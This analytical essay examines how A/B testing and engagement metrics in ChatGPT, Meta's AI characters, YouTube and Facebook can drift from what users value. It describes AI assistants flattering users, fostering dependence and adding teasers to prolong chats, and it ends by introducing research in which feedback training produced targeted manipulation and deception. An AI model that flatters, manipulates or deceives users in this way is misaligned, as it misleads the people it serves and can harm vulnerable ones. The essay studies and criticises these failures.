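In September 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy Statsig, which makes A/B testing software, for $1.1 billion, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). OpenAI's *Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig* (2025) says that Statsig had already played a central role in how OpenAI released products, and that owning it would speed up experiments. Raji, Statsig's founder, had spent ten years leading consumer engineering at Meta and took charge of product engineering for ChatGPT. The purchase shows how much OpenAI values testing but not which outcomes it tests for, because the same software can measure return visits, errors or users' later opinions.

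OpenAI soon came under commercial pressure to increase return visits. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating, and some users found it cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a list of goals that included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. In December Altman declared a "code red" over competition from Google. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, write that he put ChatGPT's mass popularity ahead of more speculative projects and wanted to pause side projects, such as the Sora video generator, for eight weeks.

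Turley gave a more considered answer in a March 2026 interview for BG2Pod's *ChatGPT* (2026). He first said that there was no single measure to optimize. When asked to divide 100 points among several measures, he put all 100 on long-term retention, meaning whether enough people come back after three months.

Three-month retention is a better target than daily return because a reply that pleases a user today can disappoint her later. But it is still a measure of engagement, and it is too slow to use for most releases. A company that makes five major updates a year releases one about every ten weeks, so it has to choose each version before it knows the three-month result for the last one. It needs a faster measure that predicts long-term retention, and daily return is an obvious candidate.

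Other developers of general assistants have disclosed less about how they choose versions. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that ordinary A/B testing will select models for retention over helpfulness. It cites users of ChatGPT and Gemini who report occasionally talking to an obviously different model. These reports make live tests likely, but they don't show which measure the companies use to pick a version. The essay also notes that Anthropic's Claude Code asks users to rate its work, so a company can test for perceived quality as well. Meta itself has documented that engagement was the goal for its characters, but the claim that developers of general assistants choose releases based on retention remains mostly an inference. OpenAI's April update is the best-supported case.

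### Guardrails, holdouts and vetoes

Companies that run feeds have had to deal with misleading test results for years, and some of their precautions would carry over to assistants.

Suppose the team in the worked example makes flattery a guardrail metric and discards every variant that flatters more than the current model. About half the variants survive. The winner's return rate is about 0.7 standard deviations above the mean instead of 1.4, and flattery falls by about 0.7 instead of rising by 0.43. The rule halves the team's gain in return rate from each release, which helps explain why a company under competitive pressure might not want it.

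A sycophancy guardrail would probably have stopped HH, whose flattery was obvious within two days, but OpenAI would have had to anticipate sycophancy and build a test for it. Scoring replies with an ordinary reward model wouldn't be enough, because such models can favor flattery themselves. Anthropic had found this by 2023, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. A more direct test is to give the assistant the same business plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and check whether its verdict changes.

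Rare harms need much larger tests than average behavior does. By the usual standards, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real change, the number of users required in each group is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

where $p$ is the share of users affected and $\delta$ is the change to be detected. To detect a rise in return rate from 40% to 40.5%, a company needs about 150,000 users in each group. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Detecting a rise to 0.08% would take about 1.2 million users per group, and the company would have to look for such signs in their conversations. In April 2025 it wasn't yet doing so. A small test could therefore show clearly that users liked HH and give no indication of what it did to the most vulnerable of them.

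A guardrail can also miss a series of small declines. If it reacts only when flattery rises by more than 0.5 standard deviations, eight releases that each add 0.4 will all pass, for a total increase of 3.2 standard deviations. A company can detect the cumulative change with a long-run holdout group, a small random share of users who stay on an old version for several months while everyone else receives the updates. It then compares the two groups.

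A holdout might have revealed the drift through the updates before HH, including GG, though it would not have stopped HH itself, which OpenAI withdrew after a few days. For Meta, keeping some users on version 7 would have shown how much of the calculated 74% gain in depth was real and lasting. But a holdout's value depends on what it measures. If OpenAI had compared only return visits, the flattering versions might have looked like a year of steady progress.

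Holdouts are also harder to run for assistants than for feeds. The company has to keep an old model running, which takes up processors, and Turley described those in the podcast interview as "zero sum". People in the holdout group miss months of improvements. The company would still need to give them safety fixes, which would make their version slightly different from the old model.

The remaining precaution is to let qualitative reviewers veto a release. Of the three, only this one would have stopped HH with what OpenAI already had in April 2025, because its reviewers had noticed the problem but lacked the power to act on it. A veto also works for failures that nobody has thought to measure. However, reviewers may reject an unfamiliar tone that users would have been right to like, and a few days of chatting won't reveal how a model affects someone over several months. A vague objection is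 hard to defend against a clear gain in daily users, so the veto needs to hold even when no metric supports it. OpenAI's promise to block releases on qualitative signals comes close to this, but the company reserved the decision for itself and did not give reviewers a formal veto in either post.

The A/B test caught the problem with version 12 of Meta's characters without any of these precautions, because it measured what went wrong. Meta could have caught it earlier by requiring each new version to have a reward-model win rate above 50% on both kinds of traffic. That rule would also have stopped version 8, which had a win rate of 49.7% on internal traffic and no clear effect on users either way.

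### What testing finds that other checks miss

Companies should keep testing assistants on live users despite the failures above. The reward model's results on user traffic were more favorable for version 12 than for any other release, and the live test showed that they were wrong. Without the test, Meta might have continued to train harder against the same reward model.

Random assignment also separates a version's effect from differences among its users, which Meta couldn't do when it compared hearts with return visits.

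Real conversations also reveal failures that developers didn't think to test for. Meta's characters often answered in English when people wrote in Hindi. The reward model was biased toward English replies to Hindi prompts, so optimizing against it would not have solved the problem and could have made it worse. Meta found the failures in live traffic, built training data from them and collected new comparisons to correct the reward model. On a difficult set of test prompts, the failure rate fell from 75% to 1.5%.

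OpenAI's case also supports testing models in live use, though less directly. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, and its A/B test wrongly favored HH. Wide release exposed HH's problems, when users could describe what they disliked in their own words. Volunteers in an early trial might have described the same problems, with far fewer people affected. A company can also survey the groups in an A/B test some time later. The case for live testing is strongest when the company measures something other than what it trained the model to produce.

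### Experiments that a language model runs

The speed of selection depends on how quickly a company can run and interpret its tests. Meta has begun to use a language model for this work. *CORAL* (Azhar, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adjusts live recommender systems, not assistants, in three-day cycles.

In one deployment, CORAL controls how many candidates each source may contribute to a video feed. At the start of each cycle, the language model receives statistics on each source, along with the changes it made in the last three cycles and their estimated effects. It proposes new allocations with a short reason for each. A separate program adjusts the proposal if it exceeds the computing budget, and the system then applies it to the live feed. The measured result is added to the model's input for the next cycle. The model's parameters never change, so it learns only from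 the record of past changes and results in its input.

The first proposal had little effect, and the second overcorrected and had no detectable effect. After several more cycles, an A/B test with millions of users showed 0.16% more viewing sessions and 0.15% more watch time. A separate set of allocations raised sessions by 0.23% among new users about whom the system had little data. In another deployment, CORAL saved millions of dollars a year in computing costs without significantly changing engagement. Azhar and colleagues estimated that running the language model cost tens of dollars per deployment.

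These gains are small, and CORAL can make only bounded changes to a few settings. The larger change is in pace, since a tuning cycle that took engineers several weeks now takes a few days. That allows about 120 rounds a year, compared with Meta's eight public releases of its characters in about seven months. People still supervise the system, but the researchers expect automated guardrails to replace them gradually. These guardrails include feasibility checks, limits on the size of each change, and safety constraints.

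The published prompt template contains instructions to improve engagement within the budget. A similar loop could adjust an assistant's system prompt, since that requires no training. A person who reads the replies before each release, as Model Behavior did with HH, would then have three days to notice that something felt wrong.

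## Routing, memory, suggestions and notifications around the model

A company can also change what users see without releasing a new model. In ChatGPT, software around the model has chosen which model answers, which facts about the user go into the prompt, what to suggest next, when to send a message and which advertisement to show. Each choice resembles what a feed does, on a smaller scale. OpenAI could use user reactions to tune any of these choices, even if it kept those reactions out of the model's training.

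Suppose a company runs two fixed models. On questions like the bakery plan, the plainer model flatters in 10% of its replies and the warmer one in 30%. If a router sends a fifth of these questions to the warmer model, 14% of replies contain flattery. If the router then learns to send four-fifths of them to the warmer model because people chat longer with it, the figure rises to 26%. As with a best-of-N selector, testing the models alone would not reveal this change.

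The software around a model can also bypass the checks that a company applies to new models. After the failed GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to treat behavior problems as reasons to block a release. But a router that retrains continuously on new logs may have no separate release for reviewers to block.

The table shows what OpenAI has documented, mostly in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, a running log of changes to the product.

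| Layer in ChatGPT | What goes in | What it chooses | User reactions with a documented role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model router (2025–2026) | Type and difficulty of the conversation, tools needed, explicit requests | A fast model or a reasoning model | Switching models; preferences between replies |
| Memory | Past chats, saved facts, files, email | Facts for the prompt | How recently and how often a user mentions something; corrections |
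| Homepage suggestions | Past chats, connected tools | Prompts to offer | None stated |
| Plugin rankings | Use after installation | Order of plugins | Continued use |
| Pulse (2025–2026) | Memory, past chats, feedback | Topics for a daily update | Thumbs; written requests |
| Texts from agents | The user's goals, connected apps | When to write, and about what | None stated |
| Advertisements | The current chat; past chats and memories if the user allows it | An ad | Engaging with ads or hiding them |

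Plugins are the only layer for which OpenAI states that continued use raises an option's rank. Any role for return visits in the other layers is an inference.

### The GPT-5 router

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it described the system as a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chose between them. OpenAI trained the router continuously on signals including when users switched models, how often people preferred a reply, and measured correctness.

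OpenAI hasn't published the rule itself. A simple version would pick the model $m$ with the highest value of

$$\hat q_m(x) - \lambda\, c_m - \mu\, t_m$$

where $\hat q_m(x)$ is the predicted quality of that model's reply to message $x$, $c_m$ is its cost, $t_m$ is the delay, and $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set how much cost and delay count. If the reasoning model has a predicted quality of 0.9 and the fast one 0.8, but the extra cost and delay subtract 0.15, the fast model answers.

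The rule depends on an accurate estimate of quality. In mathematics, measured correctness can help keep the estimate accurate, but for advice about a bakery the router would have to rely on preferences and model switches. If people tend to switch away from whichever model discourages them, the router would learn to send business plans to other models. OpenAI hasn't reported such an effect, and its "preference rates" may come partly from paid raters.

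Fortune (2025) reported that many users had assumed GPT-5 was a single model, and that many critics blamed its router for the disappointing performance. OpenAI soon let people choose between Auto, Fast and Thinking modes, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*. Sam Altman expected most users to want Auto.

The router increased the use of reasoning models. According to Altman's figures, reported by The Decoder, use rose from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among subscribers to the $20 Plus plan. Reasoning takes more computation, so the increase is some evidence against the view that the router existed only to save money.

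In December 2025 OpenAI removed it for users of the free plan and of Go, the cheapest subscription. OpenAI cited more choice as the reason in its release notes and told WIRED that these users preferred the standard chat experience. Gizmodo attributed the change to cost in an article titled *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. These accounts are compatible, since the fast model costs less and users notice a delay immediately but may never notice a mistake. To learn whether users were better off with the fast model, OpenAI would have to ask them again after they had found out which answers were right.

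Plus and Pro subscribers kept automatic switching between the fast and reasoning models until September 14, 2026, when OpenAI began retiring it for them too. They now select how much reasoning they want, and free users can press a Think button. Automatic switching has therefore largely disappeared from ordinary ChatGPT conversations, except when it is used for safety. OpenAI had already said in GPT-5's system card that it planned to merge the two models.

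Safety routing is an example of how a router can serve users by overriding their immediate preference. In 2025, when a message showed acute distress, OpenAI sent it to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. After an October update, such messages went to GPT-5 Instant, which OpenAI had trained to handle them as well as the reasoning models did. The Decoder notes that the December rollback removed this protection for free users. OpenAI justified the change by citing GPT-5.2 Instant's better scores on safety benchmarks.

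Other choices are still automatic. Since April 2026, ChatGPT has answered some common factual questions quickly, without consulting memory, when it has a high-confidence answer ready. Since October, GPT-6 has been able to choose between plain text, diagrams and interactive tools such as calculators.

OpenAI also sets how long its reasoning models think by default, and it has documented adjusting this in response to users' reactions. In January 2026 it reduced the standard thinking time for GPT-5.2 because it observed that "users prefer faster responses". It made another small cut in February after more testing. OpenAI describes these experiments as a search for the best balance between quality and speed, but hasn't explained how it measures quality. The January change also mistakenly reduced thinking time for 25 days for users who had chosen the longer Extended setting.

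### Which facts the model receives

Memory affects a reply through the facts it adds to the prompt. If the system holds ten facts about the woman with the bakery plan and has room for three, it can build 120 different prompts for the same question. A prompt that mentions her debts, her children and her failed café will probably get a more cautious answer than one that mentions her baking prizes, her boredom at work and her dislike of criticism.

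A memory selector trained on user reactions would choose among the model's inputs, much as best-of-N chooses among its replies. The selector could learn to supply the facts that lead to the most pleasing reply, even if every fact was true and the model answered as well as it could.

OpenAI has disclosed that, from October 2025, ChatGPT prioritized saved memories partly by how recent a detail was and how often the user talked about the topic. These are reasonable signs of relevance, but they favor what people like to discuss. If someone talks about her future bakery every evening but mentioned her debts only once, ChatGPT might give the debts low priority. She could correct this, because OpenAI let users see which memories had priority and change the order.

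In May 2026 ChatGPT began to draw more on past chats, files and connected Gmail accounts for paying users. OpenAI also added a list of the sources behind a personalized reply, where users can delete an item or mark it as not relevant. It warned that the list may be incomplete. In June it introduced a system that updates memories automatically. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes the system's aims as freshness, continuity and relevance, for hundreds of millions of users over several years.

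Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* lists OpenAI's results for 2025 and 2026. Factual recall rose from 67.9% to 82.8%, accuracy over time from 52.2% to 75.1%, and adherence to preferences from 55.3% to 71.3%. The gains in recall and accuracy support the benign account, since outdated memories make replies worse. Adherence to preferences is harder to interpret because it helps a user who is vegan but might not help one who dislikes bad news.

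Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) warned that the May changes could increase people's reliance on ChatGPT. That could happen without any training on return visits. A user has a reason to stay if switching means explaining her family, job and finances again, whether or not ChatGPT's replies are better. A rise in retention after a memory update therefore isn't enough on its own to show that the selected facts were useful.

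### Suggestions for what to do next

An assistant can prolong a conversation by ending its reply with an offer. In March 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce "teaser-style phrasing" such as "You'll never believe…". In May, it reported that GPT-5.5 Instant asked fewer unnecessary follow-up questions.

OpenAI hasn't explained why its model wrote teasers. Training a model to keep users talking could easily produce them, but so could training on ratings from people who like helpful offers. Not every measure of engagement favors follow-up questions, since Meta's assistant asked fewer of them after training on heart reactions. The teasers OpenAI removed may have kept some people talking. Their removal would be stronger evidence of restraint if the company had published the effect on conversation length.

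Since August 2026, the ChatGPT homepage can also show eligible paying users suggested prompts based on their past conversations and connected tools. In October, OpenAI added a feature to Codex, its coding agent, that predicts the user's next message. The user can press Tab to accept the suggestion, then edit it before sending. The feature is in beta for adult Pro subscribers and is on by default.

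Suggested prompts produce unusually clean training data, because a company can record whether the user accepted each suggestion, changed it or typed something else. OpenAI hasn't said whether it trains on these records. If it does, it can't tell from acceptance alone whether a suggestion saved the user typing by matching what she was about to write or gave her a task she hadn't thought of. Comparing users with and without suggestions would help distinguish the two effects. If suggestions mainly save typing, both groups should finish the same work in about the same number of messages. If they mostly create new requests, users with suggestions should send more messages, and the company would need to find out whether they valued the extra work.

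The plugin rankings are the clearest documented use of retention in these layers. Plugins connect ChatGPT to other services or add instructions for particular tasks. In August 2026 OpenAI began to favor the ones people keep using after installing them. Ranking by retention is probably better than ranking by installations, which would reward an attractive name, but it would still favor a plugin people open daily over one that solves a problem once a year.

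In August 2026, OpenAI also announced unlimited text chats for free users, subject to safeguards against abuse. TNW's *OpenAI removes the daily limit on free ChatGPT chats* interprets the change as an attempt to keep those users from leaving for competitors. It also cites lawsuits alleging that excessive chatbot use harmed vulnerable people. The old limit may well have existed to save computation, but it also gave heavy users a reason to stop.

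### Images that users did not request

Meta has published a measured result for one such choice. Nie and colleagues explain that the language model behind Meta's AI characters can trigger image generation during a chat to enrich the conversation. The language model writes a description, and a separate model generates the image.

Several annotators reviewed each training example, and Meta kept only the examples where they largely agreed that the moment was right for an image and that the description fitted the whole conversation. Meta put these judgments into preference data and used it to teach the chat model when to send an image. It then evaluated the new version by how users behaved.

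Version 10, which introduced these unrequested images, had 2.1% more engagement breadth than version 9, in which users had to ask for images. If the average user was active two days a week, that would be about four extra active days per 100 users each week. Nie and colleagues call the images the primary driver of engagement, but version 10 included other improvements, and they report no test of the images alone. An A/B test of version 10 with and without the images would have isolated their effect.

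Even that test would not show why users were more active. The pictures may have made stories more enjoyable or kept users in conversations they were about to end. Meta could have checked whether the model sent more pictures when users' replies were getting shorter, and whether users later wanted the feature switched off.

ChatGPT also adds images that users didn't ask for. OpenAI says they are meant to make topics such as people, places and products easier to understand. Researchers could test this by comparing how well readers answer questions about a topic with and without the images.

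### From Pulse to scheduled tasks

ChatGPT Pulse, which OpenAI launched for Pro subscribers in September 2025, came closest to a feed. It researched topics overnight based on memory, past chats and feedback. In the morning, users got a set of visual cards that they could open, save or ask about. They could give each card a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or write what they wanted to see next.

Pulse's stages resembled those of X's timeline, but Pulse generated its own items and delivered them once a day, so users couldn't scroll endlessly. OpenAI wrote that a user's feedback shaped their later updates and that Pulse improved with real use, but it didn't specify whether one person's thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings helped train a system for everyone.

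In June 2026 OpenAI announced the end of Pulse and moved proactive updates into scheduled tasks. Users can schedule a reminder, for example, or a weekly check of flour prices. A task can also watch for changes and send a notification only when it finds something worth reporting. This gives users more control over the topic, although they can still ask for a daily briefing based on their interests and past chats, much like Pulse's.

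In September, OpenAI introduced dots, agents that keep working toward a user's goals between conversations. In late October, it began a US test in which Pro subscribers' dots can text them, unprompted, with updates that may be relevant.

Someone has to decide when an update is relevant enough to send. Suppose reading a text takes the user one minute and a useful one saves her ten. The system should send a text only if the chance that it is useful exceeds 10%. At 5%, she would lose about five minutes on average for every ten texts. But if some of those texts bring her back to the app, a system rewarded for return visits would send them anyway, because its score doesn't count the time she loses. OpenAI hasn't published the rule for sending these texts or said which reactions it learns from.

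Some rules for related ChatGPT features limit use. Tasks can run at most once an hour and may pause automatically if nobody attends to them. ChatGPT can also end a background voice conversation when the user no longer seems to be there. These limits save computing power as well as users' attention, so they don't prove that the company cares about users, but a company that wanted only more activity would have less reason to adopt them.

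### Advertising in ChatGPT

In February 2026, OpenAI began testing ads in the US for logged-in adults on the free and Go plans. It began extending them to Australia, New Zealand and Canada in April and to the UK in June. The Plus, Pro, business and education plans have no ads.

The system selects ads using the current conversation and the user's earlier reactions to ads. If she has ad personalization on, it can also draw on past chats and memories. OpenAI has set these limits:

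- ChatGPT generates its answers independently of advertising, and ads are labeled and visually separate.
- Advertisers don't see conversations or personal details, only totals such as views and clicks.
- During the test, no ads appear in chats about sensitive or regulated topics, including health, mental health and politics.
- Users who say they are under 18, or whom OpenAI predicts to be, see no ads.

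OpenAI estimates a user's age with a model that considers how old the account is, the times of day when the user is active and other patterns of use. This estimate helps OpenAI exclude some users from advertising, but the same kind of behavioral data could also help hold their attention.

The promise of independent answers is specific enough for outsiders to partly test. They could compare free accounts in countries with and without ads, asking questions that don't depend on location and collecting many answers to each. If bakery owners in the countries with ads heard more about a flour company that advertises there, the promise would be in doubt. Comparing free and Plus accounts wouldn't work as well, because the two plans have used different models since October.

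But the promise covers only how ads affect answers. OpenAI could keep it and still favor model versions, suggestions or notifications that lead to more conversations, and so to more places for ads. Its revenue incentives suggest that it might, but this is an inference, and the February announcement says OpenAI optimizes answers for helpfulness.

Businesses can also try to appear in the answers themselves. In November 2026 OpenAI opened a hub where verified businesses can see how often ChatGPT mentions them and how many people click through to their websites, according to *റിലീസ് കുറിപ്പുകൾ*, a partly Malayalam edition of its release notes. These figures give businesses something to optimize, much as likes and replies do for people who post on X. A rule that separates paid ads from answers doesn't cover businesses that rewrite their websites to get ChatGPT to mention them more often.

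Recommendations can now lead directly to a purchase. The same month, OpenAI announced a wallet that lets a dot pay for goods once the user has reviewed the merchant, items and total and approved the payment. This protects the user from unauthorized charges, but she may never see the products that the dot passed over.

### Telling relevance from engagement

Return visits can't distinguish the benign explanation from the worrying one, because a faster and more accurate ChatGPT would probably bring people back more often too.

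The most direct evidence would be the training labels, which are the outcomes each component learns to predict. OpenAI listed three kinds of signal for the GPT-5 router but not their weights. With the weights, an auditor could see whether correctness counted for more than pleasing people. The auditor would also need to know which measures decided the A/B tests.

A company could also compare a learned component with a simpler rule that uses only cost, speed and measured correctness, after adjusting both to the same average cost and delay. The learned component is probably finding better options if it helps people finish more tasks and they still approve of the answers a month later. If it increases only messages and return visits, it is probably finding options that hold attention.

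To test memory, researchers could ask questions with known answers and vary only which facts about the user are in the prompt. They would compare the facts the system selects with those chosen by people who know the user's situation but not how she reacted to past replies. If the system leaves out unwelcome facts, such as debts, more often than those people do, and the answers get worse as a result, relevance is a poor explanation for its choices.

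Outsiders could test whether a system's notifications are built for relevance or retention. Researchers could set up pairs of accounts with the same interests and the same available news, then stop using one account in each pair. A system built for relevance should send both accounts about the same number of messages, or fewer to the quiet one if it treats inactivity as a sign of disinterest. A system built for retention may send more to the quiet account because its user seems to be leaving.

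## How engagement metrics come apart from what users value

Return visits, hearts and watch time are proxy metrics, measurable substitutes for what a company wants. Companies rely on them because they can't observe value directly. As the Knight First Amendment Institute explains in an essay on social media algorithms, nobody has a good way to connect showing a particular post at a particular moment to a long-term goal such as keeping a user happy, whereas engagement gives feedback on every post. The risk is proxy drift, a growing gap between the proxy and what it was meant to measure.

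### Four causes of proxy drift

Some proxies for value are flawed from the start. Early news recommenders treated a click on a headline as a sign that the article was valuable, and Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement* describes clickbait as existing entirely in the gap between clicks and value. Thumbs-up ratings of an assistant have the same flaw if people already prefer flattering answers to frank ones.

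A proxy that works for ordinary material can also fail once people or algorithms optimize for it. Comments on Facebook were a fair sign of conversation until publishers learned to write posts that provoked them. Meta's assistant had a similar problem with heart reactions, which were a fair sign that users liked a reply until training on them produced a model that said goodbye for no reason. Much of the exploitation in a feed comes from the people who post, whereas in an assistant it comes from the training procedure.

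Users or content can change while the proxy stays the same. Partnership on AI gives the example of machine learning models that stopped working when COVID changed the economy. On Facebook, an hour of use probably came to mean something different as professional video spread and personal posts declined. Meta's preference model for its AI characters lost accuracy on conversations less than a month newer than its training data.

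Finally, the system can change its users. Some European political parties told Facebook that its ranking had made them shift their policy positions. An assistant that praises a user's bakery plan every evening may make her more committed to it and more likely to reward further praise.

A company could check for these causes by asking a sample of users how much they valued each interaction and comparing their answers with the proxy. If the two differ even on replies written before any optimization, the proxy was wrong to begin with. If they differ only on optimized replies, training has exploited the proxy's errors, and giving the proxy less weight may help. If a gap opens while the system stays the same, the company probably needs newer data. But the comparison can miss a change in the users, because their answers may change along with their reactions.

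### YouTube's moves from clicks to watch time to surveys

YouTube's suggestions originally favored videos that attracted clicks. YouTube says it learned in 2011 that a click didn't mean someone had watched the video. In its example, a tennis fan looking for Wimbledon highlights clicks on one promising title after another and finds people in their bedrooms talking about the match.

Suppose 10% of viewers click on the misleading video and leave after ten seconds, while 5% click on the real highlights and watch for 20 minutes. Ranking by clicks puts the misleading video first, but ranking by expected watch time puts the highlights first, because they average 60 seconds per viewer and the misleading video averages one second.

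In March 2012, YouTube began ranking suggested videos by watch time instead of views, and views immediately fell by 20%. It announced the same change for search in October. The drop shows that the two measures favored different videos, but it doesn't show that viewers were better off. YouTube assumed they were, saying at the time that if people watched more, they were happier with what they had found. It added that more watching created more opportunities for revenue.

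YouTube later gave up that assumption. Its 2021 history was written by someone who had spent over a decade building the recommendation system and who admitted to staying up late watching random videos instead of learning a language. YouTube now asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts only time spent on videos rated four or five as "valued watchtime". Most people don't answer, so YouTube trains a model to predict their ratings and checks its predictions against answers that weren't used in training.

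Viewers can be very satisfied with a video that YouTube doesn't want to recommend, such as one claiming that the Earth is flat. Human evaluators therefore judge the quality of information in some videos, a model extends their judgments to the rest, and the results can override the other signals. YouTube would still have to decide what it should promote even if it measured satisfaction better.

Value and engagement don't always conflict. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months. YouTube now lists long-term viewer satisfaction as one of its recommender system's two goals, but its published history of the system doesn't include the weights for predicted survey responses, so outsiders can't tell how much those predictions affect the ranking.

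### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook's best-known change of metric, announced in January 2018, was an attempt to move away from passive viewing. Mosseri (2018), then head of News Feed, wrote in *Bringing People Closer Together* that the company would predict which posts people would want to discuss with their friends and show those higher. He also promised to keep demoting posts that goaded people into commenting. Mark Zuckerberg expected time spent on Facebook to fall but said the remaining time would be more valuable.

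Drawing on internal documents, the Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports that Facebook had a second motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and the company feared that people might eventually stop using the site.

Under an internal point system, a like earned one point, a reshare without text five, and a significant comment 30, with multipliers that depended on how the people were connected. One BuzzFeed post about things that white people say drew 16,000 comments, many from readers attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. If half of the comments counted as significant, they earned as many points as 240,000 likes, before multipliers. The reported formula did not distinguish hostile comments from friendly ones.

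In tests that August, time spent on Facebook had fallen as predicted, the decline in comments had slowed, and the number of daily users had mostly improved. But many users surveyed by Facebook's data scientists that summer felt their feeds had become worse. According to one memo, posts from close connections were more trustworthy and meaningful to users, but the boost for comments and reshares outweighed those benefits.

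Publishers and political parties adapted to the change. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative as a result. Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement.

Some of this evidence is weak. The parties were describing their own behavior, and BuzzFeed, whose chief executive complained to Facebook, had lost traffic. Facebook's own experiments are more convincing. In early tests, false content spread less when Facebook reduced a boost for posts likely to collect comments and shares as they passed down a chain of reshares. Facebook made that change for civic and health topics in spring 2020. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg didn't want to extend it broadly if that meant a material loss of meaningful social interactions, so the company was judging the change by the same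 faulty metric it was meant to correct.

Facebook replied that any optimization gets exploited in some ways and that it had a team to limit the damage. A spokesman added that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, which is true but doesn't address the narrower finding. In August 2021 Facebook announced it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

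### A user with two sets of preferences

A company that only wanted its users to be happy could still make these mistakes. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model a platform that has this aim but can observe only how long people stay. They compare it to a party host who sees a guest emptying a bowl of potato chips and refills it, although the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

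The model divides the user into an impulsive self and a reflective self, and treats the reflective self's preferences as the ones that count. She consumes items one at a time, under these assumptions:

- Each item gives the reflective self an average value $\bar v$ until she has had enough. After each item, she still wants more with probability $q$.
- Each item also costs her $W$, the value of what she could have done instead.
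- With probability $p$, an item appeals to the impulsive self, who goes straight on to the next one. The reflective self can leave only when this doesn't happen.
- The reflective self knows what a visit is worth on average and stays away if the value is negative.

A visit therefore has two phases. The first lasts $1/(1-q)$ items on average, each with a net value of $\bar v - W$. In the second, she has had enough but keeps going for another $p/(1-p)$ items, each of which costs her $W$. If she visits at all, the expected number of items $T$ and the expected net value $S$ are

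$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad S = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

Let $W = 1$, $\bar v = 2$ and $q = 0.8$, and suppose the company changes only $p$, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the content's "moreishness".

| Moreishness $p$ | Items per visit | Net value per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.833 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

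Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can vary only moreishness, or how much its content makes users want more, the level that maximizes engagement always leaves the user with zero net value. As moreishness rises to that level, engagement doubles while value falls, and the user quits if it rises any further.

More engagement can also be a good sign. If $q$ rises from 0.8 to 0.9 with no moreishness, she consumes ten items and gets a net value of ten. Session length alone can't distinguish this visit from the worthless ten-item visit in the table.

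Many real changes make items both more moreish and better. Suppose $\bar v$ rises from 2 toward 4 as $p$ rises from 0 toward 1. The value of a visit then climbs from 5 to a peak of about 9.7, at around seven items. Early tests would correctly show engagement and value rising together. But if the company continues to maximize engagement, visits reach about 19 items and their value falls to zero.

Return visits may also be a poor safeguard. In the model, the user comes back whenever a visit has any value to her, so she returns as reliably at $p = 0.8$ as at $p = 0$, although she gets a fifth of the value. If users differed in how much they valued the content, some would leave earlier and give the company some warning. But real users may also misjudge what a visit is worth and keep returning even when visits leave them worse off.

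In a chat, the user gets her bakery question answered in the first phase. The second phase begins if a teaser at the end of a reply draws her into another exchange. Because she has to write each message, $p$ is probably lower than in a feed that plays the next video automatically, though suggested prompts reduce that difference.

### People prefer the assistant that agrees with them

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that people's judgments of replies can favor the wrong ones. Ratings can therefore mislead, as session length can, even though someone who rates a reply has at least stopped to judge it.

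Across all the data in a study of 11 AI models, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The data included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were at fault in a dispute. The community had decided that these posters were at fault, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases.

In the most realistic of their experiments, 800 participants each recalled a real conflict and discussed it with an assistant for eight turns. The researchers had instructed one version of the assistant to endorse the user's actions and another to disapprove of them. People who talked to the endorsing version rated themselves as 25% more in the right and 10% less willing to apologize or make amends. They also rated its replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and gave a 13% higher rating for how likely they were to use it again for similar questions.

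A company that compared these two assistants by ratings would choose the sycophantic one. Nobody had trained it on those ratings, so the ratings were a wrong proxy from the start.

The size of the effect is less certain. The experiments had no neutral assistant, so some of the preference for the endorsing assistant may be dislike of the disapproving one. The researchers measured whether people intended to return, not whether they did. In the live study, nobody established who had been at fault, so some participants may have been right to feel more confident. Two other experiments avoided this problem by using written disputes in which crowds had judged the person to be in the wrong. Endorsing replies had larger effects in those experiments, raising participants' sense of being right by 62% and 43%, although they were only imagining themselves in the situation.

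The researchers also told some participants that a reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. People trusted the reply less when they were told it came from an AI, but its agreement influenced their judgment just as much. Labeling replies as AI-written would therefore be a poor remedy for this influence.

### Training on feedback from simulated users

If people reward flattery, training an assistant on their feedback can do more than make it flatter everyone. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what such training could produce. The experiment is dated, since its main model had only 8 billion parameters and its largest had 27 billion, but it still clearly demonstrates the mechanism.

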